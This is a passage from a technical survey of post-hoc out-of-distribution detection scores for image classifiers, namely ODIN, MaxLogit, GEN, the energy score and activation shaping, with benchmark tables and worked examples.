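Both hᵢ and g are computed from the penultimate activations. hᵢ measures how well the image matches class i, for instance by the cosine of the angle between the activations and the class's weight vector. g is a single number between 0 and 1 that divides all the logits, as a temperature does, but it varies from image to image. The network trains on the usual labels, and after training the detector discards g and uses the largest hᵢ as its score. Training doesn't force hᵢ and g to match the two probabilities that inspired them, so the design has to be judged by its results.

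On the same eight datasets, the cosine version had AUROCs of 98.3% to 99.9% for CIFAR-10 and 95.3% to 99.9% for CIFAR-100. However, it requires training a new classifier, so it is not a post-hoc method. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 77.0% to 75.9%.

Hsu and colleagues also ran a test that separates new classes from new conditions. They trained a network on photographs of 173 kinds of object and showed it photographs of other objects, as well as quick line drawings of the original ones. These are the AUROCs:

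| Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN without OOD tuning | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 69.8% |
| Known classes, line drawings | 78.8% | 96.4% | 96.9% |

Both versions of ODIN were much better than MSP at detecting the change of style but worse at detecting new classes. In a system that should reject only new classes, most of that improvement would count as false alarms.

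### Later benchmarks

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues shows a similar split. They chose settings on separate validation images whose classes do not appear among the OOD test images. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD images, then far-OOD images. TempScale is MSP with a calibration temperature. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Training data | MSP | TempScale | ODIN | Generalized ODIN |
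|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 88.1 / 91.0 | 82.9 / 88.0 | 89.1 / 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.9 / 78.7 | 79.9 / 79.3 | 77.2 / 85.7 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 / 90.1 | 83.7 / 90.8 | 80.3 / 91.7 | 77.3 / 92.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 / 85.2 | 77.1 / 87.6 | 74.8 / 89.5 | 70.8 / 85.5 |

ODIN is worse than MSP on near-OOD images in all four rows and better on far-OOD images in three. Generalized ODIN beats MSP on far-OOD images in all four rows, but beats it on near-OOD images only for CIFAR-10. TempScale, the smallest modification of the three, improves on MSP in all eight comparisons, by at most 2.3 points.

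ODIN's weakness on near-OOD images is more obvious at a fixed threshold. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an FPR95 of 76.2% for ODIN on CIFAR-10, against 48.2% for MSP. The AUROCs it lists match the near-OOD figures above. If it also follows the benchmark's convention for FPR95, ODIN would reject about three quarters of the familiar images at a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For ImageNet-1K, *OODD* (2025) lists an FPR95 for ODIN of 72.5% on near-OOD images and 44.0% on far-OOD images.

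Results on ImageNet also depend on the network. Huang and colleagues found that ODIN reduced average FPR95 from MSP's 64.5% to 53.2% on a DenseNet, but only from 77.0% to 73.0% on a large ResNet. *DAVIS* (Hassan et al., 2026) reports that ODIN's FPR95 was about 13 points lower than MSP's on both a DenseNet and MobileNet-v2, a small network designed for phones. On EfficientNet-b0, which is also compact, ODIN's FPR95 was one point higher than MSP's, and its AUROC was 78.4% compared with MSP's 82.5%.

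## What does softmax discard, and does the largest logit recover it?

MSP and ODIN both take their scores from softmax probabilities, which stay the same when every logit rises or falls by the same amount. Adding a constant c to each logit gives

exp(zᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + c) = eᶜ exp(zᵢ) / (eᶜ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

= exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax probabilities reflect the differences between the logits but not their overall level, so inputs A, with logits (10, 2, 1), and B, with logits (5, −3, −4), have identical probabilities.

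MaxLogit, which some papers call the maximum logit score (MLS), skips softmax and uses the largest logit as the score:

S(x) = maxᵢ zᵢ

MaxLogit gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 5. Input C, with logits (10, 9.5, 1), also scores 10, although its top two logits are close and its top probability is only 0.62. MaxLogit reflects the level of the logits but doesn't measure how far the top class is ahead of the others, which is most of what MSP measures.

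### Lookalike classes

In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed MaxLogit because they thought competition between classes was often misleading. When a classifier has hundreds of classes, many look alike, such as similar breeds of dog. If the exact breed is hard to determine, the classifier spreads its probability over several breeds. This lowers the top probability, so MSP wrongly flags a familiar photograph as novel.

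Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes. A familiar photograph of a dog gets a logit of 12 for each of five similar breeds and 0 for every other class. An unfamiliar image gets a logit of 9 for one class and 0 for the rest. The top probability is 0.20 for the dog and 0.89 for the unfamiliar image, so MSP wrongly gives the unfamiliar image the higher score. MaxLogit ranks them correctly, with scores of 12 for the dog and 9 for the unfamiliar image.

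Hendrycks and colleagues tested the idea with two ResNet-50 networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The table gives the AUROC of MSP, then of MaxLogit.

| Unfamiliar images | ImageNet classifier | Places365 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% → 100% | 93% → 96% |
| Noise with only two pixel values | 89% → 98% | 89% → 93% |
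| Computer-generated blobs | 80% → 79% | 72% → 98% |
| Textures | 80% → 87% | 65% → 79% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 75% → 77% | not tested |
| Scenes (Places365) | 79% → 83% | not tested |
| Scenes of 69 other kinds | not tested | 61% → 64% |
| Reported mean | 85.2% → 87.2% | 76.0% → 85.8% |

On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the average AUROC rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%. This fits the argument about lookalike classes.

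However, more than half of the mean improvement on Places365 comes from the blobs. MaxLogit gained only three points on new kinds of scenes, the hardest and most realistic test for that classifier. The six MSP results for ImageNet also average about 83.8%, not the stated 85.2%, so either the stated mean or at least one of the results must be wrong. The true mean gain on ImageNet could be closer to 3.5 points than to 2.

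Their FPR95 figures use unfamiliar images as the positive class, so each figure is the share of familiar images the detector rejects when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. MaxLogit reduced the average from MSP's 41.3% to 35.8% on ImageNet and from 53.0% to 36.6% on Places365. It brought no improvement on the new kinds of scene, where FPR95 was 88% with MSP and 89% with MaxLogit.

### Several objects in one picture

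Softmax is even less suitable when a picture can have several correct labels. A photograph of a dog beside a car should produce high logits for both classes, but softmax would split the probability between them. Classifiers for such pictures usually make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks of this kind on PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, two collections of everyday photographs. They took the unfamiliar images from 20 other categories, including dolphins, croissants and Venus flytraps. MaxLogit had an AUROC of 90.9% on PASCAL VOC and 90.3% on MS-COCO. The best of the other methods they tried, which compares the density of points around an image with the density around its neighbours, reached 68.4% and 70.2%. Averaging all the logits worked about as well as guessing. Applying softmax to the MS-COCO logits and using MSP reduced the AUROC by 19.6 points.

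They also tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, where the detector must find the unfamiliar object in an otherwise ordinary picture. To make the StreetHazards dataset, they placed 250 kinds of unexpected object, such as kangaroos and grandfather clocks, in a driving simulator and rendered each scene with matching light and shadow. For BDD-Anomaly, they used real driving footage and removed all images with motorcycles, bicycles or trains from the training data. MaxLogit raised the AUROC from 87.7% to 89.3% on StreetHazards and from 87.7% to 92.6% on BDD-Anomaly.

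Many false alarms occur at the edges of objects. Where a road meets a pavement, the network splits probability between the two labels, so MSP drops and the detector wrongly flags an anomaly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the largest logit may stay about the same as the top label changes from "road" to "pavement". MaxLogit produced fewer false alarms along these edges, though still many.

### Does the level matter?

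MaxLogit clearly helps in some settings, but its advantage over MSP need not come from the level of the logits. Let z̄ be the average of an image's logits, and let U₁ be the average gap between the top logit and the others, as in the analysis of ODIN. Then

max z = z̄ + ((K − 1)/K) U₁

For A, this is 4.33 + 5.67 = 10, and for B it is −0.67 + 5.67 = 5. Adding a constant to every logit changes only z̄, so softmax discards z̄. U₁ depends only on differences between logits, which the probabilities preserve.

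Ordinary training does little to make z̄ informative. The training objective depends only on the softmax probabilities, so shifting all the logits equally doesn't change it. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the K weight vectors in the last layer sum to zero, so their average stays the same. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks weights during training, pulls that average towards zero. Once the average is close to zero, z̄ is nearly the same for every image, and MaxLogit ranks images almost exactly as U₁ does.

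ODIN without its input perturbation also ranks images by U₁ at a high temperature, so the two scores should perform similarly. *GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) tested both on six ImageNet classifiers, and their average AUROCs were within 0.8 points of each other on every one. ODIN cannot use the level, so the level seems to have added little. It also adds little in the dog example, where the average logit is close to zero for both images. MaxLogit ranks them correctly because it doesn't penalise the dog photograph for its four close rivals.

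In multi-label image classifiers, by contrast, training adjusts each logit separately, so the level of the logits carries meaning. This may be one reason applying softmax did so much harm there.

### The length of the feature vector

Each logit depends on the length and direction of the penultimate activation vector, so a high MaxLogit means that the vector is long, points towards a known class, or both. MSP also tends to rise with the vector's length, but if two classes share the largest logit, it can't exceed 0.5, however long the vector is.

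In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) found that MaxLogit and the energy score, which they call "magnitude-aware", did best overall. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, MaxLogit averaged an AUROC of 94.4% on six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 93.4% for MSP. In tests where the new classes were held out from the same dataset or taken from a similar one, MaxLogit averaged 90.3% and MSP 88.9%. They also found that familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, both on CIFAR-10 and on a collection of bird photographs.

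Their larger experiments, with ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and on the birds, separate new classes from new conditions:

| Images to detect | MSP | MaxLogit |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, average | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| Known classes in new conditions, average | 75.5% | 77.9% |
| Artistic renditions of ImageNet classes | 80.5% | 86.7% |

MaxLogit was better at detecting that a picture was a drawing or a sculpture, but no better at detecting that it showed a new class. As with ODIN, this extra sensitivity is a drawback if the system should reject only new classes.

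Researchers also disagree about whether familiar images generally have longer feature vectors. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out of Distribution Detection*, report that training makes the vectors longer for familiar images than unfamiliar ones. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, reply that this evidence comes mostly from simple networks trained for an unusually long time. In the ImageNet networks they examined, photographs from the near-OOD set NINCO often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet's own photographs. Noise and other artificial images tended to have shorter ones, perhaps because images with little variation in colour activate the network weakly.

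If this is right, feature length helps most with the artificial images common in older tests and can mislead on photographs of real but unknown objects. That would fit the Places365 results, where MaxLogit gained 26 points on blobs and three on new kinds of scene. Feature length can also mislead on artificial images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) notes that unrecognisable patterns can still activate a network strongly.

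Zhang and Xiang (2023), in *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split MaxLogit into a part for direction and a part for length. They found that MaxLogit succeeded mostly because of direction and that length limited its performance, so they proposed weighting the two parts separately. The result contradicts Wang and colleagues' explanation of why magnitude-aware scores succeed, but not their finding that MaxLogit often beats MSP.

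How much magnitude helps also depends on the network. When Wang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on blends of two images, MaxLogit fell behind MSP on the six unfamiliar datasets. Guglielmo and Masana found that the energy score, which is usually close to the largest logit, had an average AUROC of 84.0% on a ResNet-50 but only 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B, a newer and differently designed network.

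### Unused information in the probabilities

If the level of the logits adds little, a better use of the probabilities might do as well as MaxLogit. Hendrycks and colleagues found some evidence for this in 2019. For each class, they averaged the probabilities of the validation images assigned to it, which gave a typical pattern that included the probabilities of similar-looking classes. They scored each new image by how closely its probabilities matched the nearest pattern. This method, KL matching, had a mean AUROC of 88.7% on ImageNet, slightly above MaxLogit, and 85.8% on Places365, the same as MaxLogit. Its lead on ImageNet came from the blobs. They preferred MaxLogit because it needs no extra data.

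Liu and colleagues designed the generalized entropy score (GEN) to work from a single image's probabilities. Training pushes a classifier to give one class a probability of 1 and the others 0, so they measure how far the probabilities are from that ideal, in a way that magnifies small departures. With the probabilities sorted from largest to smallest, the score is

S(x) = −Σₘ pₘ^γ (1 − pₘ)^γ

where the sum runs over the M largest. They recommend γ = 0.1 and M = 100 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

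The small exponent lets low probabilities noticeably affect GEN even when they have no visible effect on MSP. For example, one in a million raised to the power 0.1 is about 0.25. The effect resembles dividing the logits by a temperature of 10, since p^0.1 is proportional to exp(z/10). GEN limits the number of classes in the sum because hundreds of tiny probabilities, which vary more or less at random, could otherwise dominate it.

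In the dog example, GEN gives the familiar photograph −28.5 and the unfamiliar image −40.6, so it ranks them correctly without using the logits. The five likely breeds lower the photograph's score by only about 4. The unfamiliar image scores lower because its remaining 11% of probability is scattered over 999 classes, and each of the 99 that GEN includes lowers the score by about 0.4.

Liu and colleagues tested the score on six ImageNet classifiers, with AUROCs averaged over four unfamiliar datasets:

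| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.0% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RepVGG | 78.0% | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| ResNet-50-D | 78.0% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT | 89.3% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| DeiT | 79.4% | 76.8% | 84.6% |
| Swin | 87.6% | 88.4% | 91.5% |

GEN beat MSP on all six, while MaxLogit was worse than MSP on three. GEN's advantage is less consistent at a fixed threshold. On BiT, its FPR95 was 81.0%, worse than MSP's 78.7%. Liu and colleagues examined the effect of γ and M on the same datasets they used for testing, which they acknowledge is unsuitable for real applications. On two further datasets, GEN still led the other post-hoc scores by about one point.

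Müller and Hein compared the scores more broadly, on 44 ImageNet models and five unfamiliar datasets. With familiar images as the positive class, FPR95 averaged 52.7% for MSP, 49.0% for MaxLogit and 43.6% for GEN. GEN did better than MSP on all 44 models, but MaxLogit did worse than MSP on 11, including a ResNet-50. MaxLogit beat GEN on nine models, eight of them vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

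GEN also works with a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities, if it returns enough of them and does not round the small ones to zero.

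## Does the energy score measure how likely an input is?

MaxLogit uses the largest logit and ignores the others. The energy score combines all K logits into one number:

S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed the energy score as a replacement for MSP. They argued that it is preferable in theory because it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which is high where training images are common and low where they are rare. If the energy score tracked this density, a low score would mean that an image is unlikely under the training distribution. That is much closer to what out-of-distribution detection requires than the classifier's confidence in its label.

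### From the softmax denominator to a score

Liu and colleagues define the energy of an input as −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum is the denominator of softmax. The energy score is this energy with its sign reversed. The name comes from physics, where a system is more likely to be in a low-energy state.

Taking the logarithm of the top class's softmax probability gives

log MSP = z_max − S(x)

or, rearranged, S(x) = z_max − log MSP. Since MSP lies between 1/K and 1, the term −log MSP lies between 0 and log K, and so

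z_max ≤ S(x) ≤ z_max + log K

When the classifier is confident, the energy score is almost the same as MaxLogit. When it is uncertain, the energy score is higher, by up to 2.3 with ten classes and 6.9 with 1,000. For the three inputs from earlier:

| Input | Logits | MSP | MaxLogit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| B | (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 5 | 5.0005 |
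| C | (10, 9.5, 1) | 0.62 | 10 | 10.47 |

The energy score ranks C highest, although C's label is the most uncertain. Liu and colleagues consider MSP flawed rather than the energy score. Log MSP is the top logit minus the energy score, and both tend to be higher for familiar images, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal.

Giving ambiguous images a higher score helps detection when a familiar image resembles several classes. In the earlier example of a dog that could belong to any of five breeds, the energy score is 13.6 for the dog and 9.1 for the unfamiliar image, a wider gap than between their MaxLogit scores of 12 and 9. It hurts detection when the unfamiliar images are the ambiguous ones. Gursoy and Mansard (2026) report in *TriScore* that, on an ImageNet vision transformer, AUROC was 79.8% for MSP, 75.9% for MaxLogit and 70.7% for the energy score.

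The score can also include a temperature, as T log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T). Liu and colleagues found that raising T from 1 to 1,000 made detection worse, whereas raising it had improved detection with ODIN. The decline may be because the score approaches T log K plus the average logit at high temperatures, and ordinary training does little to make that average informative. Liu and colleagues therefore set T to 1, which leaves the score with no settings to tune.

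### The 2020 experiments

Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six out-of-distribution datasets, including SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Each cell gives the result for MSP, then for the energy score.

| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 56.0% → 33.7% | 89.8% → 92.6% |
| Places365 | 59.5% → 40.1% | 88.2% → 89.9% |
| Textures | 59.3% → 52.8% | 88.5% → 85.2% |
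| SVHN | 48.5% → 35.6% | 91.9% → 91.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.8% → 8.3% | 95.7% → 98.4% |
| LSUN, resized | 52.2% → 27.6% | 91.4% → 94.2% |
| Mean | 51.04% → 33.01% | 90.90% → 91.88% |

The mean FPR95 fell by 18 points, while the mean AUROC rose by only one. On Textures and SVHN, AUROC fell although FPR95 improved. FPR95 depends on a single, fairly lenient threshold, whereas AUROC covers all thresholds. The AUROC loss on Textures is too large to come only from thresholds that accept more than 95% of familiar images, so at some stricter thresholds the energy score must accept more textures than MSP does.

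On CIFAR-100, the mean FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, and the AUROC rose from 75.5% to 79.6%. Over three quarters of the improvement in FPR95 came from cropped LSUN, where it dropped from 66.5% to 35.3%. On SVHN, the FPR95 rose slightly. The energy score also had a lower mean FPR95 than ODIN, by about three points on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100.

To illustrate the advantage, Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image with one from SVHN. The top probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. MSP already ranks the two images correctly, and AUROC depends only on ranking, so the wider gap between the energy scores doesn't matter for AUROC. The example also doesn't distinguish the energy score from MaxLogit, because by the formula above the top logits must be about 11.2 and 7.1.

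### Reading a classifier as a density

The density interpretation comes from Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint probability of an image and a class:

p(x, i) = exp(zᵢ) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one over all possible images and classes. Adding up the classes gives the density of the image alone:

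p(x) = Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Z, so that log p(x) = S(x) − log Z

Dividing p(x, i) by p(x) gives the ordinary softmax probabilities, so the interpretation is consistent with the classifier's existing output. Nobody can compute Z for a realistic network, but it is the same for every image and so doesn't affect their ranking. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, defend the energy score for this reason. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, likewise describe it as "provably aligned with the density of inputs".

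The algebra is correct, but p(x) is the density of a model built from the logits, which need not resemble the density of the training images. Almost any function of an image defines some density in this way, so the argument must also show that training a classifier makes the two densities similar.

### Why the loss does not fix the score

The usual training objective, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. It depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding the same number c(x) to all of an image's logits doesn't change the loss, even if c(x) differs from image to image. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as softmax's extra degree of freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits are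 "meaningless on their own".

Adding c(x) = −2S(x) to every logit changes the energy score from S(x) to −S(x), which reverses the ranking of every pair of images. An AUROC of 91.9% becomes 8.1%, while the labels, probabilities and loss stay the same. With c(x) = −S(x), the logits become log probabilities and every image has an energy score of zero. Because different energy scores can go with the same probabilities, nobody can recover the energy score from a classifier that returns only probabilities.

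Adding the same vector to the weights of every class in a network's last layer adds the same linear function of the penultimate activations to every logit. Any linear function of those activations can be added this way, but not an arbitrary function of the image.

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that the problem arises even for a perfect classifier. Li was also one of the researchers who proposed the energy score. Their example uses classes with Gaussian distributions. Suppose there are two equally common classes on a line, centred at 2 and −2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The logits −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2 give the correct class probabilities, and their energy score equals the log density plus a constant. Adding x²/2 to both gives 2x − 2 and −2x − 2, with the same probabilities but a very different energy score:

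| Position x | Energy score, first logits | Energy score, second logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0, midway between the classes | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2, the centre of a class | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 10, far from both classes | −32.00 | 18.00 |

The second version gives its highest score to the point at 10, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest class. A network's last layer has the same linear form, with the penultimate activations in place of x, so its energy score can keep rising as the activation vector gets longer. The score works as a detector when unfamiliar images produce short vectors. They often do, although Müller and Hein found exceptions among ImageNet networks.

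Morteza and Li propose a score called GEM, which fits a Gaussian to each class's penultimate activations and computes the energy from those Gaussians. GEM reduced the mean FPR95 from 73.6% to 57.0% on CIFAR-100 but raised it from 33.0% to 37.2% on CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis distance gave almost the same results as GEM on both datasets, so the gain on CIFAR-100 probably comes from modelling the activations, with little contribution from the energy formula.

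### Does training raise the score of familiar images?

Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that cross-entropy training lowers the energy of familiar images, and so raises their scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p_y − 1 for the correct class y and pⱼ for every other class j. These derivatives add up to zero, so a small step of size η against the gradient raises the correct logit by η(1 − p_y), lowers the others by the same total, and leaves the average logit unchanged.

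The effect on the energy score depends on the probabilities, because raising logit i slightly raises S(x) by pᵢ times as much. If the step changes the logits directly, the total change is approximately

ΔS ≈ η [p_y(1 − p_y) − Σⱼ≠y pⱼ²]

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score rises by 0.14η if the first class is correct and falls by 0.36η if the third is. It always rises once the correct class has more than half the probability, so the argument holds for most training images late in training.

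This falls short of showing that the score measures density. Probabilities add up to one, so a density that rises around the training images has to fall somewhere else. Cross-entropy has no term that lowers the score of unfamiliar images, and because all images share the same weights, training may raise their scores too. (Liu and colleagues add such a term in a separate, retrained version, which fine-tunes the classifier on auxiliary outliers and reduces the mean FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%.)

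The zero sum also helps to explain what the score does measure. Averaging log pᵢ = zᵢ − S(x) over all the classes gives

S(x) = z̄ − (1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ

where z̄ is the average logit. As with MaxLogit, plain gradient descent with weight decay tends to make z̄ nearly constant across images. What remains depends only on the probabilities, and it grows as they become less evenly spread. In such a network the energy score is another measure of confidence, though one that takes more account of the unlikely classes than MSP does. For A and B the second term is 5.67, and for C it is 3.64, so C owed its first place entirely to its high average logit. This fits the view of Li and colleagues, whose objection to MSP covers the energy score too.

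### Could a classifier learn the density by accident?

The loss permits any level for the logits, but training may still favour some levels over others. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training unintentionally aligns the hidden density with the data. Their evidence comes from the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels, which often highlight the parts of an image that matter to a person, even though the loss would allow them any structure. These gradients became more informative when Srinivas and Fleuret added a training term that pulls the hidden density towards the true one, and less informative when they weakened the alignment. This gives the conjecture some indirect support, but it concerns the gradients of logits, not the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images.

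Grathwohl and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they trained a classifier to model the density as well as the labels. Their method, JEM, adds a second objective to cross-entropy. At each training step, it generates images by taking 20 small, noisy steps towards higher energy scores, usually starting from images generated earlier. It then raises the scores of real training images and lowers those of the generated ones. Training was unstable, and they regularly had to restart it.

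If the energy score detects unfamiliar images because it approximates the density, this training should improve detection. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a different network. CelebA contains photos of celebrities' faces.

| Training and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 93% | 85% | 62% |
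| JEM, MSP | 89% | 87% | 79% |
| JEM, log density | 67% | 67% | 75% |
| Ordinary classifier, energy score | 91% | 87% | 78% |

JEM's log density is its energy score minus a constant, and it did worse on all three datasets than both JEM's MSP and the energy score of an ordinary classifier. This comparison isn't conclusive, because JEM may have learned the density badly, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the energy score works by measuring density.

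Even an accurate density might not be enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues also tested Glow, a generative model whose density can be computed exactly. After training on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 images from SVHN with an AUROC of 5%, which means it almost always gave the SVHN house numbers the higher density. In his master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein (2021) found that energy models trained as densities were not inherently better detectors than other density models on most of the tabular and image datasets he tried.

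One possible reason is that a point can have a high density even though samples almost never fall near it. In a standard Gaussian distribution with 1,000 dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 32 units away. A detector based on density alone would rank the centre as the most in-distribution point. Liu and colleagues cite the failures of generative models as a reason to use a classifier instead, so density is an awkward justification for their score.

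### Correcting for class offsets

Gursoy and Mansard address a narrower problem with the level of the logits. Some classes may have larger logits than others on familiar images in general, whatever the particular image shows. They calculate each class's average logit μᵢ over as many as 5,000 familiar validation images and subtract it before computing the energy:

S(x) = log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose the average logits for three classes are 2, 0 and −2. Inputs with logits (6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6) have the same ordinary energy score, about 6.0. After subtracting these averages, the first input scores 4.1 and the second 8.0, because a logit of 6 is further above average for the third class than for the first.

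Centring subtracts the same averages for every image, so it removes only the average of c(x). Cross-entropy still leaves c(x) free to vary from one image to the next.

The correction made little difference. Averaged over four ImageNet networks, the AUROC was 81.3% with centring and 81.8% without. On images altered to fool the classifier, the figures were 60.8% and 61.0%. Gursoy and Mansard therefore use centred energy as only one part of TriScore. The other two parts measure how close the classifier is to changing its answer and how much its probabilities shift when the image is flipped or cropped. On each of the four networks, TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 methods compared on the altered images, between 62% and 72%. On ordinary unfamiliar images it averaged 82.7%, behind seven of the other methods.

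## How does editing a network's activations help, and when does it backfire?

The scores described so far use the penultimate activations unchanged. Activation shaping first clips, removes or rescales some of them, then passes the edited vector through the same last layer and computes a score from the new logits, usually the energy score. This more than halves the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar on some networks, but on others the detector wrongly ranks most unfamiliar images above familiar ones.

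### Four operations

Suppose a network has six activations in its penultimate layer, and the logit of its top class is their sum. A familiar image produces (2.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1) and an unfamiliar one produces (5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0). Both logits are 8, so MaxLogit cannot separate the images, but most of the unfamiliar image's logit comes from a single activation.

Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, proposed capping every activation at a constant c:

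aⱼ → min(aⱼ, c)

They set c at a percentile of the activations that familiar images produce, so a 90th-percentile cap leaves 90% of familiar activations unchanged.

Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced ASH, which works from the other end. It sets an image's smallest activations to zero, up to the p-th percentile of that image's own vector. The three versions of ASH treat the survivors differently. ASH-P leaves them alone. ASH-B replaces each with the same value, chosen so that the total equals the sum before pruning. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(r), where

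r = Q / Q_p

Here Q is the sum of all the image's activations and Q_p is the sum of those above the percentile.

In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the scaling factor but dropped the pruning. Their method, SCALE, multiplies the whole activation vector by exp(r).

In the example, suppose c is 2 and two activations lie above the percentile. The familiar image then has r = 8/4 = 2 and a factor of 7.39, while the unfamiliar one has r = 8/6.5 = 1.23 and a factor of 3.42.

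| Operation | Familiar image | Its logit | Unfamiliar image | Its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | (5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 8 |
| ReAct | (2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 7.5 | (2, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| ASH-P | (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (5, 1.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 6.5 |
| ASH-B | (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | (4, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 8 |
| ASH-S | (18.5, 11.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 29.6 | (17.1, 5.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 22.3 |
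| SCALE | (18.5, 11.1, 7.4, 7.4, 7.4, 7.4) | 59.1 | (17.1, 5.1, 3.4, 1.7, 0, 0) | 27.4 |

ReAct and SCALE favour the image whose activations are spread more evenly, while pruning alone favours the image whose activations are more concentrated. ASH-B makes the two images' activation vectors identical here because the same two units survive in both. In a real network with 2,048 units, different units usually survive for different images.

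DICE (Sun and Li, 2021) edits the last layer's weights instead of the activations. For each class i and activation j, it averages the contribution wᵢⱼaⱼ over the training images to get vᵢⱼ. It keeps the weights with the k largest values of vᵢⱼ and sets the rest to zero. It then uses the same weights for every image.

Suppose a class has weights (0.5, 2, −1), and familiar images produce average activations of (0.2, 1.5, 0.8). The average contributions to the class's logit are then 0.1, 3 and −0.8. If DICE keeps only the weight with the largest contribution, the logit of an average familiar image rises from 2.3 to 3. The logit of an unfamiliar image with activations (4, 0.5, 0) falls from 3 to 1, because DICE removes the contribution of the first unit, which this image activates strongly but which rarely matters for this class.

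The methods need different amounts of data. ReAct needs a sample of familiar images to set the cap, and Sun and Li used the whole ImageNet training set to calculate the weights' contributions for DICE. ASH and SCALE need no training images because they calculate a separate threshold from each image. All four methods still require someone to choose a percentile or a share of weights. In the original ReAct and DICE experiments, the researchers made this choice using images of random noise, while Xu and colleagues checked their choice for SCALE on a separate validation set of real unfamiliar images.

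### What clipping achieves

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with unfamiliar images from iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes. The energy score alone had a mean FPR95 of 58.41%. Clipping activations at the 90th percentile reduced it to 31.43%. FPR95 fell most on iNaturalist, from 55.7% to 20.4%, and least on Textures, from 53.7% to 47.3%.

| Clipping percentile | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on ImageNet |
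|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 58.41% | 86.17% | 75.08% |
| 99 | 44.57% | 90.45% | 75.12% |
| 95 | 35.39% | 92.39% | 74.76% |
| 90 | 31.43% | 92.95% | 73.75% |
| 85 | 34.08% | 92.05% | 72.91% |
| 80 | 41.51% | 89.54% | 71.93% |
| 65 | 74.62% | 74.14% | 67.14% |

Clipping only the top 1% of activations gave about half of the improvement. Clipping at any percentile from 85 to 95 worked well, but clipping at the 65th made detection worse than not clipping.

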